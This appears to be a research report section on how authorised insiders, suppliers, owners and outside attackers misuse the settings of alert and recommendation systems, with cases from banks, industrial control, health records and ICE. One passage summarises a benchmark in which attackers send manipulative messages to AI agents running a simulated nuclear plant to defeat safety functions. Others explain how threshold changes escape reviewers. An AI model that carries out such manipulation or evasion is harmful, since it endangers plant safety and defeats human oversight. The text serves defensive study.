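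These frauds were attacks on cash withdrawal systems, not AI recommendation systems. A withdrawal limit is a fixed rule that involves no model, and the cash machine applies it without a person deciding. The closest parallel is the setting that controls fraud reports, which does the same job as the routing settings in a recommendation system. The frauds show that criminals will steal a login to reach a control panel, and that changing a few values can be worth tens of millions of dollars.

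The cash machine frauds do not show that such an attack could stay hidden for long. Missing cash exposed them within hours or days, but a raised fraud threshold might leave no sign except a gradual rise in losses. A thief at a cash machine also has to remove the limit and deal with the fraud reports separately, whereas raising a fraud threshold does both at once.

### Parameters and alarms in industrial control

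In MITRE's catalogue of attacks on industrial equipment, *Modify Parameter* (2020) covers changes to the values that control a machine, such as how many seconds a motor runs. A separate entry on alarm settings, described earlier, covers changes that stop staff from finding out. In an attack on sewage pumping stations in Maroochy, Australia, the intruder altered the data that controlled the pumps and, according to MITRE, also disabled the alarms at four stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. The intruder's laptop had a program developed to reconfigure the utility's control computers.

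In a more recent example, attackers interfered with a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, late on 22 January 2024. The company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings, and repairs took almost two days while temperatures were below freezing. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024), in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, concluded that the attackers had used FrostyGoop, a program that can read and change values in industrial controllers. The attackers may have entered through a router nine months earlier, and they had copied stored login details from the company's system in November and December. Because the network had few internal barriers, they could send commands directly to the heating controllers.

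The attackers used what MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) calls "legitimate Modbus commands". Modbus is a standard language for industrial devices that dates from 1979. The altered controllers reported that the water was hot when it was cold, according to SecurityWeek. The attackers also replaced the controllers' internal software with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on, so staff could not see what was happening.

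FrostyGoop resembles an attack on a threshold mainly in that the controllers carried out valid commands from someone with no right to give them. A recommendation system would do the same with a valid request to change its threshold. However, FrostyGoop made the equipment give false readings, which is more like corrupting a patient's temperature reading than changing the score at which a hospital raises the alarm.

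The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies, describes a less closely related campaign from 2026. It reports that Iranian-affiliated hackers used the manufacturers' own configuration software to connect to controllers that were exposed to the internet. They disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe with no warning to staff. At one site, they left the existing program in place but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. This changed the program itself, which in a recommendation system would be closer to rewriting the software than to adjusting a setting. The route is still relevant, because a tool that lets an engineer configure equipment remotely also lets an intruder do so if the equipment accepts the connection.

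The usual defences in this field assume that an attack will involve a suspicious source or value. MITRE's suggested rules for detecting changed parameters look for values outside the safe range or commands from unapproved sources. To avoid alerts about routine maintenance, they flag a change only when it cannot be attributed to someone authorised to make it. This is sensible in a factory, where engineers adjust equipment all the time, but it would miss a dishonest engineer, and probably an intruder who uses an engineer's login from the usual workstation. The rules also depend on knowing which values are dangerous. This is easier for a boiler, which may burst at a certain pressure, than for a fraud threshold, where 2.5 is reasonable for one bank and disastrous for another.

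### What an attacker gains by reading a setting

An attacker who can influence their own score can benefit from knowing the threshold, without changing anything. Suppose a fraudster has worked out that larger payments get higher scores, so that $1,500 scores 1.5, $2,000 scores 2.0, and so on. The fraudster knows that the threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 and considers every value in that range equally likely. If a payment that raises an alert earns nothing, the best choice is to stay at $1,500, because a payment of $1,750 would bring in a sixth more but raise an alert a quarter of the time. If a clerk reveals that the threshold is 2.0, the fraudster can send payments of just under $2,000 and earn a third more on each without raising any alerts.

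Other settings are just as informative. The exemption list shows which accounts or categories to use, and a fraudster who sees that alerts stop once the day's quota is full can wait until later in the day. Reading these values doesn't change them, so a comparison with the approved baseline would show nothing wrong.

Thresholds are also hard to keep secret from the people who work with them. If alerts display their scores, the lowest score a reviewer sees will be close to the threshold. In the bank example, if a reviewer handles 50 randomly assigned alerts a day, the lowest score among them would be only about 0.01 above the threshold on average. Hiding the settings page from that reviewer achieves little unless the bank also hides the scores, but the scores help reviewers decide which cases to take first. Outsiders can learn something about the threshold by trial and error, but they may lose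 an account or attract an investigator with each failed attempt.

Secrecy prevents the public from checking how a system treats them. The case for it is stronger when people have more control over their scores. A fraudster who knows a threshold can choose the size of a payment to avoid it, but a suspect in the UK police's face searches can do little with the knowledge that the similarity threshold is 0.80, since anyone able to hide their face from a camera would do so whatever the threshold was. Publishing that threshold would therefore help suspects little, and it would let outsiders work out which groups bear most of the false matches.

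### What AI security tests leave out

Research on attacks against AI systems has largely concentrated on people who lack this kind of access. For example, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control room of a nuclear power station, where five AI agents with different roles run the plant together. An attacker sends them messages, either by posing as a regulator, manager or supplier or through a compromised assistant program, and can adapt each message to the previous response. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. Across four leading models, between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions succeeded.

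The study explicitly excludes attackers who can change settings, whether through legitimate operator credentials, direct access to the control console, or the ability to modify the simulator's configuration. It distinguishes between attackers who see only a brief summary of the plant's response and those who see its full state and why each defence allowed or blocked a message.

Lee and colleagues had good reason to exclude attackers at the console. They wanted to know whether messages alone could mislead a team of AI agents, and an attacker at the console would not need to mislead anyone. If such attackers counted, a high success rate would reveal little about the models. But most insiders have far less power than that. An employee who can adjust one threshold within a permitted range, or switch off one check during maintenance, cannot simply shut down the plant's safety systems. The study's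 design does not address how much harm such an employee could do.

Yet the experiment contains settings of this kind. Ten protective filters can each be on or off, and a safety adviser among the AI agents can be absent, able only to advise, or able to veto decisions. Lee and colleagues varied these settings themselves to measure how well the defences worked, and found that the same defences could lower the success rate of attacks against one model and raise it against another. In a real control room, somebody would have the right to choose these settings, and even a well-meaning person could make the plant less safe by adding a defence that had worked with a different model.

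Other work, including NIST's taxonomy and the German-led threat model, has the same omission as *NRT-Bench*. Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition of penetration is an exception, and some researchers have studied changes to the configuration of AI agents. But for systems that score cases and advise a person, most of the evidence about misused access comes from court cases and regulators' investigations, where the person using the settings page was usually authorized to use it.

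## What happened when insiders, suppliers and owners misused settings?

US banks must by law look for money laundering. Their software screens transactions and raises an alert when one looks suspicious. An analyst reviews the alert, and if they find no innocent explanation, the bank sends the government a suspicious activity report. U.S. Bank and TD Bank both weakened this screening to save money and later admitted it, so their settings and motives are publicly documented in unusual detail. Both cases were misconduct by the system's owner rather than attacks by outsiders.

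### U.S. Bank's alert caps

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that receives banks' reports, describes how U.S. Bank configured a commercial monitoring program called Searchspace. The bank had set up 22 "queries", or rules that looked for signs of suspicious activity. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it configured the program to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that generated the most. Another setting blocked new alerts on any account that had raised one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the later activity was. The queries were fixed rules, not machine learning, but like an AI recommendation system, they passed cases to a person who decided what to do.

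The chief compliance officer matched the number of alerts to the size of the staff so that the bank could employ fewer investigators. The bank had 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work had asked for more, and wrote in a December 2009 memo that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that an increase in the number of alerts reviewed was "imminent and necessary". The caps stayed in place for more than four years after the memo.

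The bank knew that its alert limits missed transactions it should have reported. From 2007, its investigators reviewed samples of transactions that fell just below those limits. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the investigators regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and in some tests as many as 80%. In November 2011, the staff put the average for the past year at 50%. They repeatedly asked for lower thresholds and more resources, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

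These results were hard to defend under the rule from the earlier bank example. A wasted review takes up an investigator's time, while a missed report may let a money launderer keep operating. If half the transactions just under the limit were worth reporting, the bank could justify ignoring them only if a wasted review did more harm than a missed report. Even if only 25% were worth reporting, a wasted review would have to do more than a third as much harm as a missed report.

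Chan and colleagues' argument that the best threshold depends on staffing does not fit U.S. Bank's case. The argument assumes fixed capacity, but the bank chose how many investigators to hire, and the law required it to match its monitoring to the risk. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered caps based on staff numbers reckless. If the bank's managers had believed the argument, they could have put it to the regulator.

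To measure the damage, the bank later ran old transactions through corrected monitoring, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth more than $700 million. In their announcement, prosecutors presented these figures as the result of six months of faulty monitoring. FinCEN's breakdown is more complicated because the bank did several reviews of different failings, each covering periods of six months.

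| What the bank reviewed | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate review | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Cash transfers through an outside money transmitter | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | Over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the 1,528 reports in the top two rows to the suppression of alerts. The other 593 (28%) resulted from other failings, so the usual total of 2,121 overstates what the reviews found about the caps. But that total probably understates the full harm by much more, since the caps lasted at least five years and the reviews covered only parts of that time.

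The reviews yielded about one report for every 11 new alerts, far below the rates in the bank's own tests. The two results are compatible because the tests sampled transactions just below the limits, where suspicious activity is likely to be most common, and because one report can cover several alerts. A consultant who sampled 68 suppressed accounts from 2013 found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).

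The caps were one of several bottlenecks. In 2013, a check of just three queries found that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been useful. Another check that June, on wire transfers, found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts (with some possible double counting) and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them. If the bank had removed the caps without hiring anyone, some of the extra alerts would therefore have gone unreviewed.

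The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warned it several times against limiting its monitoring to match its staffing. Bank officials responded by hiding the practice. One employee kept any mention of limited resources out of one meeting's minutes. When new managers took over the anti-money-laundering work in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the caps and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013, employees drafted slides for the chief executive that warned of "[m]anipulation of system output through use of alert caps", and the chief compliance officer deleted the references to caps. The same year, the anti-money-laundering officer described the programme in a memo as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

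The OCC had been asking for an independent check of the software since 2008, and one might have exposed the caps sooner. Instead, the employee who managed Searchspace wrote the "validation" himself. A colleague signed it after the manager assured him that he was not validating anything. The manager told the colleague that an outside review would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that "[u]ntil we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient."

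Neither FinCEN nor the prosecutors explain how the OCC finally learned of the caps. The bank removed them in 2014, and in October 2015 it agreed to a consent order with the OCC over its monitoring and staffing. In February 2018, its parent company accepted criminal charges and a $528 million penalty, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after two years of good conduct. The bank paid FinCEN another $70 million.

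FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Two subordinates had warned him that the caps made the system inadequate, and FinCEN penalised him because he had the power to act on those warnings and did too little. It did not accuse him of entering the caps into the software.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, the most important setting was which transactions to screen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty, describes a system of about 40 "scenarios". These were rules like U.S. Bank's queries, again with no sign of machine learning. After about 2011, the bank screened no domestic electronic transfers (the type that carries wages and household bills). It also left out most cheques and all transfers between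 its own accounts. This had the same effect as exempting whole categories in the invented bank example, but on a far larger scale.

Senior managers of the anti-money-laundering group kept the exclusions because more monitoring would have raised costs. The parent company expected every department to keep its budget flat each year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". In 2012, staff proposed scenarios for monitoring domestic transfers, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success. The group spent less on US anti-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although the bank's profits rose by about 26% in that time.

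Many smaller decisions had a similar effect. Between 2014 and 2022, the bank removed at least nine scenarios and added none. It stopped updating its list of the riskiest countries after 2013, while executives removed many countries from the scenarios that used it. The only threshold changes they approved for those scenarios were ones that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Each change could pass for routine tuning because reducing false alarms is a normal aim, but an operator who accepts only changes that reduce alerts will keep losing true alerts too.

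Some gaps may have begun as honest maintenance that the bank did not finish for years. In about 2011, it switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, saying it would test them, adjust their thresholds and put them back. It left them off until late 2022. Meanwhile, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars without the alerts these scenarios might have raised.

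The bank also added monitoring that could catch almost nothing. In 2017, it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. More than three years later, it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited a personal customer's Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use nearly the whole allowance within five days to raise an alert. In July 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was literally true but didn't show whether the monitoring was effective.

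Between January 2018 and April 2024, the exclusions left 14.6 billion of the bank's transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. That was 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. Most of this money was presumably ordinary wages, rent and bills, and nobody has established how much of it was criminal. Prosecutors put known laundering at about $671 million, which three networks moved through the bank's accounts.

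Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest of these networks, moved about $474 million through the bank and gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. He told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD's policies were by far the most permissive. Five employees helped another network by opening accounts, issuing cash cards and unfreezing accounts, often for a fee. They are the closest example in these cases to the dishonest insider described earlier, but prosecutors do not describe any of them changing the monitoring settings. A launderer who can choose between banks may not need anyone to change a threshold, because some bank may already have one that suits the launderer.

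Regulators, the bank's own auditors and outside consultants repeatedly criticised the monitoring from 2013 onwards. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, the bank told the OCC that it was developing better monitoring of high-risk customers, but it had put that project on hold and never finished it. In 2021, when a colleague asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, an anti-laundering manager replied "Easy target". The bank did not report one laundering network until investigators alerted it in April 2022, by which time the network had moved nearly $120 million. It recognised what the five employees were doing only after police arrested one of them in October 2023.

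TD's executives also had a clear warning from a competitor's $528 million penalty, but they did not pay to reduce the risk. The statement mentions an unnamed US bank that settled with the Justice Department in February 2018, partly because it had stopped testing its thresholds. The description matches U.S. Bank. A TD executive told an oversight committee that TD, by contrast, did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". But TD had effectively stopped such testing by the start of 2018, and over the next five years it tested one of its about 40 scenarios.

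TD had a better argument for some of its exclusions than U.S. Bank had for its caps. If hardly any wage payments are suspicious, screening them all may produce thousands of false alarms for every launderer, and excluding them can be the right decision. But TD needed evidence that suspicious payments were that rare, and it had not systematically reviewed the exclusions since 2008. Its 2012 risk assessment had rated domestic transfers "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them.

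In October 2024, TD Bank became the first national bank in the US to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* It agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties and accept an independent monitor.

### Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts

While the banks reduced the number of recommendations, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco supplier of electronic health record software, added recommendations that suited a paying customer. Its software showed doctors alerts about the patient they were seeing, and the company controlled what triggered an alert and how it was worded. It let an opioid maker influence both in return for nearly $1 million. The company admitted in a settlement that the scheme aimed to increase opioid prescriptions, according to *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) from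 HHS-OIG, the inspector general of the US health department.

The criterion that triggers an alert and the alert's wording both affect what doctors do. Suppose an alert about pain treatment appears for patients who rate their pain at 7 or more out of 10. Lowering the criterion to 4 would show doctors the same advice for many more patients, most of them in less pain. An alert that lists a class of drugs among the options may also lead to a different prescription from one that only asks the doctor to assess the pain. Neither change requires a false statement, and a doctor seeing the alert would have no way to tell who had paid for it.

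In this case, the supplier was serving a third party. The medical practices that used the software had not sold anything, and a practice with perfect control over its own logins would still have received the same alerts. One decision by the supplier affected every practice that used the feature.

The effect on patients is harder to count than a bank's missing reports. A doctor decided on each prescription, and many patients might have received the same drug without the alert. Estimating the alert's effect would require comparing similar patients whose doctors did and did not see it, or prescriptions before and after it appeared. The drug company's payment of nearly $1 million suggests that it expected the alerts to influence doctors.

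Federal authorities uncovered the arrangement through criminal and civil investigations. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, roughly 150 times what it had taken from the opioid maker.

Practice Fusion's alerts followed set criteria rather than machine learning, but this is otherwise the closest US case to an AI recommendation system, because the software proposed a course of action to a professional who then decided. It also shows that misuse can stay hidden even when the recommendations are visible. U.S. Bank's analysts never saw the suppressed cases, whereas Practice Fusion's doctors saw every alert and could reject any of them. But the doctors didn't know that an opioid company had paid for the alerts, which would have made them suspicious.

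### The investigation into X

A social media feed is a recommendation system in a looser sense, because it scores posts and chooses which ones to show to members of the public. X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts with machine learning, so a proven case of misuse there would usefully add to three cases that involve fixed rules. So far there are only allegations, which X denies.

In January 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received reports from a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution, who both alleged that someone had used X's algorithm for foreign interference. The office gathered evidence from French researchers and public bodies, and on 9 July it asked the gendarmerie to investigate the company and unnamed individuals. Its statement (Parquet de Paris, 2025) listed two suspected offences, each by an organised group: altering the operation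 of a data-processing system, and fraudulently extracting data from one. X replied that it "categorically denies these allegations", according to Newsday, and called the investigation politically motivated.

The case has since grown well beyond the algorithm. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 over allegations that included the spread of child sexual abuse images and deepfakes (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). X called the allegations "baseless", and its owner, Elon Musk, called the investigation "a political attack", according to Lawfare. Prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. The US Justice Department had also declined to help. In a letter that the Wall Street Journal reported and Fortune (2026) summarised, it accused France of misusing its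 justice system to interfere with an American business.

On 6 May 2026, the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation, which would make them official suspects (Parquet de Paris, 2026). If any of them does not respond to a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in late August one of the prosecutors, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book. This suggests that the judges had not yet taken that step.

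There are now nine suspected offences. One is "falsification" of the operation of a data-processing system by an organised group, which seems to continue the original allegation about the algorithm. Most of the others concern the handling of personal data, illegal content on the platform, or the output of Grok, X's built-in chatbot.

Neither the July 2025 statement nor the May 2026 one identifies which setting was changed, when, or how the change affected what users saw. Without these details, the three tests for telling an attack from a policy dispute can't be confidently applied. X's owners are entitled to decide how X ranks posts, so a change they ordered would be authorised in the ordinary sense. The prosecutors would still have to show that it broke a duty to someone else, and perhaps that X had hidden it. If an outsider or a single employee had made the change against the company's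 wishes, X would be the victim. The public allegation of "foreign interference" could cover either case.

### Which misuse comes to light

The three proven cases all concern fixed rules, but a cap, an excluded category or a sponsored criterion would work in much the same way on a model's scores. Machine learning would probably make some faults harder to spot. Anyone who reads TD's rule for Zelle payments can compare $9,000 in five days with a limit of $10,000 in 30 days and see that the rule will almost never apply. But no one can tell whether a threshold of 0.8 on a model's score is sensible without running cases through the model.

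Authorities with the power to demand internal documents built all three cases. They had ample evidence from the two banks, which had kept their faulty settings for years and whose employees had objected in writing. U.S. Bank could also recover many of the missing alerts because it had stored the transactions. Banks have regulators who examine them routinely and a law that defines what they must report. Many other operators of recommendation systems have no such regulators or law, so similar conduct by them could continue without anyone able to demand the records.

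The cases include almost no small or brief changes. None involves an analyst who exempted a friend's account, or a manager who raised a threshold for one weekend. Such changes may be rare, or they may go unnoticed, because a single exemption barely changes a bank's totals and a careful insider would leave no memo. The cases that reach court are probably larger, longer and better documented than typical misuse.

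The rate of misuse can't be calculated from these cases because the number of operators who could have done the same and the share of misuse that authorities find are both unknown. Three proven cases would imply six in total if authorities find half of all misuse, but 300 if they find one case in a hundred.

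## Do the people who receive the recommendations notice and correct the change?

In 2018, journalists learned that software used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could no longer recommend releasing anyone. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes an ICE spokesperson's reply that "[f]inal custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". The Home Office defended its face searches similarly. Researchers can test ICE's claim because the agency recorded both the software's recommendation and the final decision, and the date of the change is known.

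### How the detention tool works

ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment across the US in January 2013 to help decide whom to detain until an immigration court hears their case. The tool adds up points from database records and an interview, then rates each person low, medium or high for danger to the public and for flight risk (the risk that they will disappear before the hearing). *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) lists the four recommendations the tool could originally make: detain, detain but allow release on bond (a sum paid as security), release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, giving reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

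ICE has changed the tool's points, the cutoffs between ratings, and the table that turns ratings into recommendations, all of which are operator settings. The tool uses a weighted checklist, not machine learning, but is otherwise a typical recommendation system.

The system rarely recommended release even before the change. By December 2013, it did so in only 0.6% of cases, according to ABA Journal. In New York, it did so in about 5% of cases between January 2013 and June 2017, according to calculations from ICE's records in *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020). Hausman, a former civil liberties lawyer, wrote the declaration for people suing ICE.

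### The change of 5 June 2017

The best evidence on how staff responded comes from *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025). On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations and made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a jump in decisions on the day of a sudden change. People arrested just before 5 June were probably much like those arrested just after. A trend that had built up over months would appear as a slope on both sides of the date, so a jump on 5 June suggests that something that day caused it.

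Releases, outright or on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5% of all decisions. Officers rejected recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors partly offset this by becoming more likely to overrule an officer who had chosen release. If staff had corrected for the new settings, they would have rejected many more recommendations to detain, and releases would have stayed near 10%.

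The loss of the "release" recommendation probably explains only part of the five-point drop. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release. If the tool recommended release in 5% of cases, as in New York, those recommendations led to release in fewer than 2.5% of cases, so losing them explains at most half of the drop. If it recommended release in only 0.6% of cases, losing them explains almost none of it. The rest of the drop presumably came from people whom the tool would once have referred to a supervisor and now recommended detaining. ICE had also changed the flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new recommendations.

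### Did staff follow the software or the policy?

The study's design accounts well for gradual trends and slow changes in who is arrested. It accounts less well for anything else that happened on the day the settings changed, such as an instruction from management. It also cannot show why staff complied. They may have trusted the tool, or they may have taken its new settings as a sign of what their superiors wanted.

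Koulish and Evans argue that staff in New York changed their decisions before the tool changed its recommendations. President Trump signed an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and officers received new instructions in February. Between February and May, the rate at which supervisors overrode the tool for people it rated a low danger to the public rose from about 15% to almost 40%. The rate fell in June, when the tool stopped recommending release.

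The annual figures in Hausman's declaration support this account. "Low-risk" here means a low rating for both danger and flight.

| New York | All cases: released | All cases: bond allowed | Low-risk cases: tool recommended release | Low-risk cases: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 19% | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| 2014 | 26% | 14% | 71% | 54% |
| 2015 | 6% | 2% | 64% | 23% |
| 2016 | 6% | 0.1% | 73% | 42% |
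| 2017 | 2% | 0.1% | 61% | 14% |
| 2018 | 1% | 0.0% | 0% | 3% |
| 2019 (to September) | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |

In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people, all before the June change. ICE released only 33 low-risk people all year, so staff must have rejected at least 78% of those recommendations. The declaration says the change in the tool "precipitated" the change in final decisions, but in New York most of the fall in releases came earlier, with the overall release rate dropping from 26% to 6% by 2015.

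Detentions after June 2017 also point to policy rather than over-reliance on the tool. In 2018 and 2019, the tool referred 206 of New York's 233 low-risk people to a supervisor without recommending either detention or release. Supervisors still detained at least 198 of them (96%), the same result the tool reached elsewhere.

An earlier change to the tool had a similar outcome. In February 2015, under President Obama, the tool stopped recommending bond. New York staff allowed bond in 559 cases in 2014 and in one case in 2016. But ICE had also adopted new enforcement priorities in late 2014, and the total number of cases fell by more than half, so this comparison is less reliable than Hausman's later one.

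The New York figures do not refute the 2025 study, since a trend that began in February cannot easily explain a jump on 5 June. Staff in some offices may have changed their decisions before the software changed, while others waited for it. The reason staff follow the tool matters for security. If they follow it because they trust it, they will also follow it after an intruder changes the settings. If they follow it because it matches what their managers want, they may resist a change in the other direction. ICE staff rejected most recommendations to release and almost none to detain, which suggests that a change is least likely to be corrected when it agrees with what the organisation already prefers.

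### The dispute over the change

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with the executive order, according to Defense One (2018). The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting some migrants live freely while they wait for a hearing. On this view, an elected government had decided to detain more people, and software that still recommended release would have been out of date.

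Critics reply that the law does not allow a blanket policy for people whose detention is optional. Evans and Koulish argue in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the tool gave "a veneer of risk to a tool of punishment". In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders sued, saying that each person was entitled to an individual decision. According to the lawsuit, as reported by The Intercept, immigration judges released about 40% of the people ICE had detained. That figure suggests that many detentions were needless, but it does not prove that officers misjudged the evidence they had, because judges hear cases weeks later and may see more.

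By the three tests used for the earlier cases, this was a policy dispute rather than an attack. ICE had authority over its own tool, and the purpose was contested. Disclosure was poor. The executive order was public, but the software change became known only when Reuters reported it about a year later. ICE's spokesperson also said that the tool could still recommend bond, although it had not done so in any of the 11,185 New York decisions after 13 February 2015. Hausman concludes that agencies should be as open about policy changes made through software as about any other policy change.

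### Why a hidden change is harder to notice

ICE officers were well placed to spot a bad recommendation because they had each detained person in front of them, and the tool could show "low" for both risks next to advice to detain. But when someone raises an alert threshold, cases that no longer trigger an alert never reach the staff.

The cases that reviewers still receive may make the system look better. Suppose someone at the invented bank raises the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5, and the bank moves surplus reviewers to other work so that the rest still handle 50 alerts a day each. Each remaining reviewer now finds about ten bad payments a day instead of five, so the system seems to them to have improved. Flooding is easier to notice because reviewers receive the extra alerts themselves.

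If alerts display their scores, reviewers still have one clue, because the many scores they used to see between 2.0 and 2.5 would suddenly disappear. But they would have to remember the old range, and judging one payment at a time doesn't require that.

Rare events also give staff little to learn from. In the sepsis study described earlier, the sepsis rate was 3.3% and the detection rate was 62%. At those rates, the system would miss about 1.25 cases a month in a hospital ward with 100 stays a month. If someone raised the threshold until the detection rate fell to 50%, it would miss about 1.65. Even if staff eventually recognised and counted every missed case, the increase would take more than two and a half years to stand out from chance by two standard deviations. Few nurses or doctors keep such a count in their heads, and many will have changed wards by then.

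Officers get one-sided feedback on detention decisions. They may hear about a released person who disappears or commits a crime, but a detained person has no chance to show that they would have come to court. ICE could have used judges' later decisions as a partial check, but it did not measure how often judges granted bond to people it had refused to release. Nor did it measure how often people whom the tool recommended for release absconded, according to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. ICE answered that it had not designed the tool to predict judges' rulings. From January 2017, ICE had no office in charge of the tool, as HSToday reports from a 2024 audit by the same inspector general. The change to the recommendations came five months into that period.

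U.S. Bank's investigators did notice their missing cases, but only because they sampled transactions below the alert limits.

### Experiments on wrong advice

Laboratory studies can show whether people spot bad advice. In *When AI Persuades*, 205 adults each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation. They were recruited at a US university and through an online marketplace for small jobs. The AI's answer was wrong for 30 of the 40 questions. A language model wrote the explanations in various styles, some with citations or statistics, to make both right and wrong answers sound plausible. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

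Overall, participants trusted wrong answers only about 0.4 points less than right ones. In roughly 65% of ratings, they said they had relied on the explanation, and in these ratings average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). This comparison probably overstates the danger, because people who spotted an error from their own knowledge would often have given that as their reason, which would have excluded their ratings from this group. When participants did rely on their own knowledge, the difference was larger (4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones), but they still rated wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale on average.

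On easy questions, participants' trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, compared with 4.76 for right answers). Although three-quarters of the advice was wrong, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session.

The participants reported their trust but made no decisions with consequences, and they were not doctors or fraud analysts judging cases in their own field. Professionals might do better on familiar cases or worse under time pressure, which the experiment did not include.

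An earlier paper by members of the same group simulates people's behaviour rather than observing it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, assume that a person decides whether to rely on an AI by weighing its past performance against their own confidence, the stakes, the difficulty and the time available. After each decision, the person judges how well the AI did and adjusts their trust. In the simulation, attacking more often did not always do more harm, because visible mistakes made the person stop relying on the AI. A few well-timed attacks after a run of good advice could have more influence.

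If real people behave this way, raising a threshold is a particularly safe attack for the attacker. It creates no visible mistakes that would reduce trust, and the higher share of correct alerts may increase trust. Neither study tests this, because both concern wrong outputs that a person sees, and neither involves a threshold that someone changed in secret. The ICE study is closer because the settings really changed, but staff had learned from the executive order which way the agency was moving.

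### When people do override bad advice

People sometimes reject recommendations in large numbers. Between July 2012 and December 2013, ICE officers overrode the detention tool in 21.9% of 228,095 cases, according to DHS OIG. ICE then changed the scoring, and the rate fell to 7.6% in the first eight months of 2014. The inspector general observed that ICE was measuring whether the tool matched "the decisions officers would already make". A low override rate can therefore mean that the operator has adjusted the advice to suit the staff, so it is poor evidence that the advice is good.

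It also means staff can influence settings they aren't allowed to edit. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish (2019) concludes from 1.4 million cases that officers' preferences explain later changes to the tool. If an operator treats overrides as errors and adjusts the tool to reduce them, employees who consistently reject one kind of recommendation may get it removed.

People seem more likely to override a tool's recommendations when they are independent of the body that sets it. Hausman cites criminal courts where judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, whereas ICE officers almost never overrode advice to detain. Judges do not answer to the body that sets the tool, while an ICE officer's supervisor can reverse the officer's decision. But independence is not a complete defence, since Hausman also cites research by Albright in which changed recommendations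 had large effects on bail decisions.

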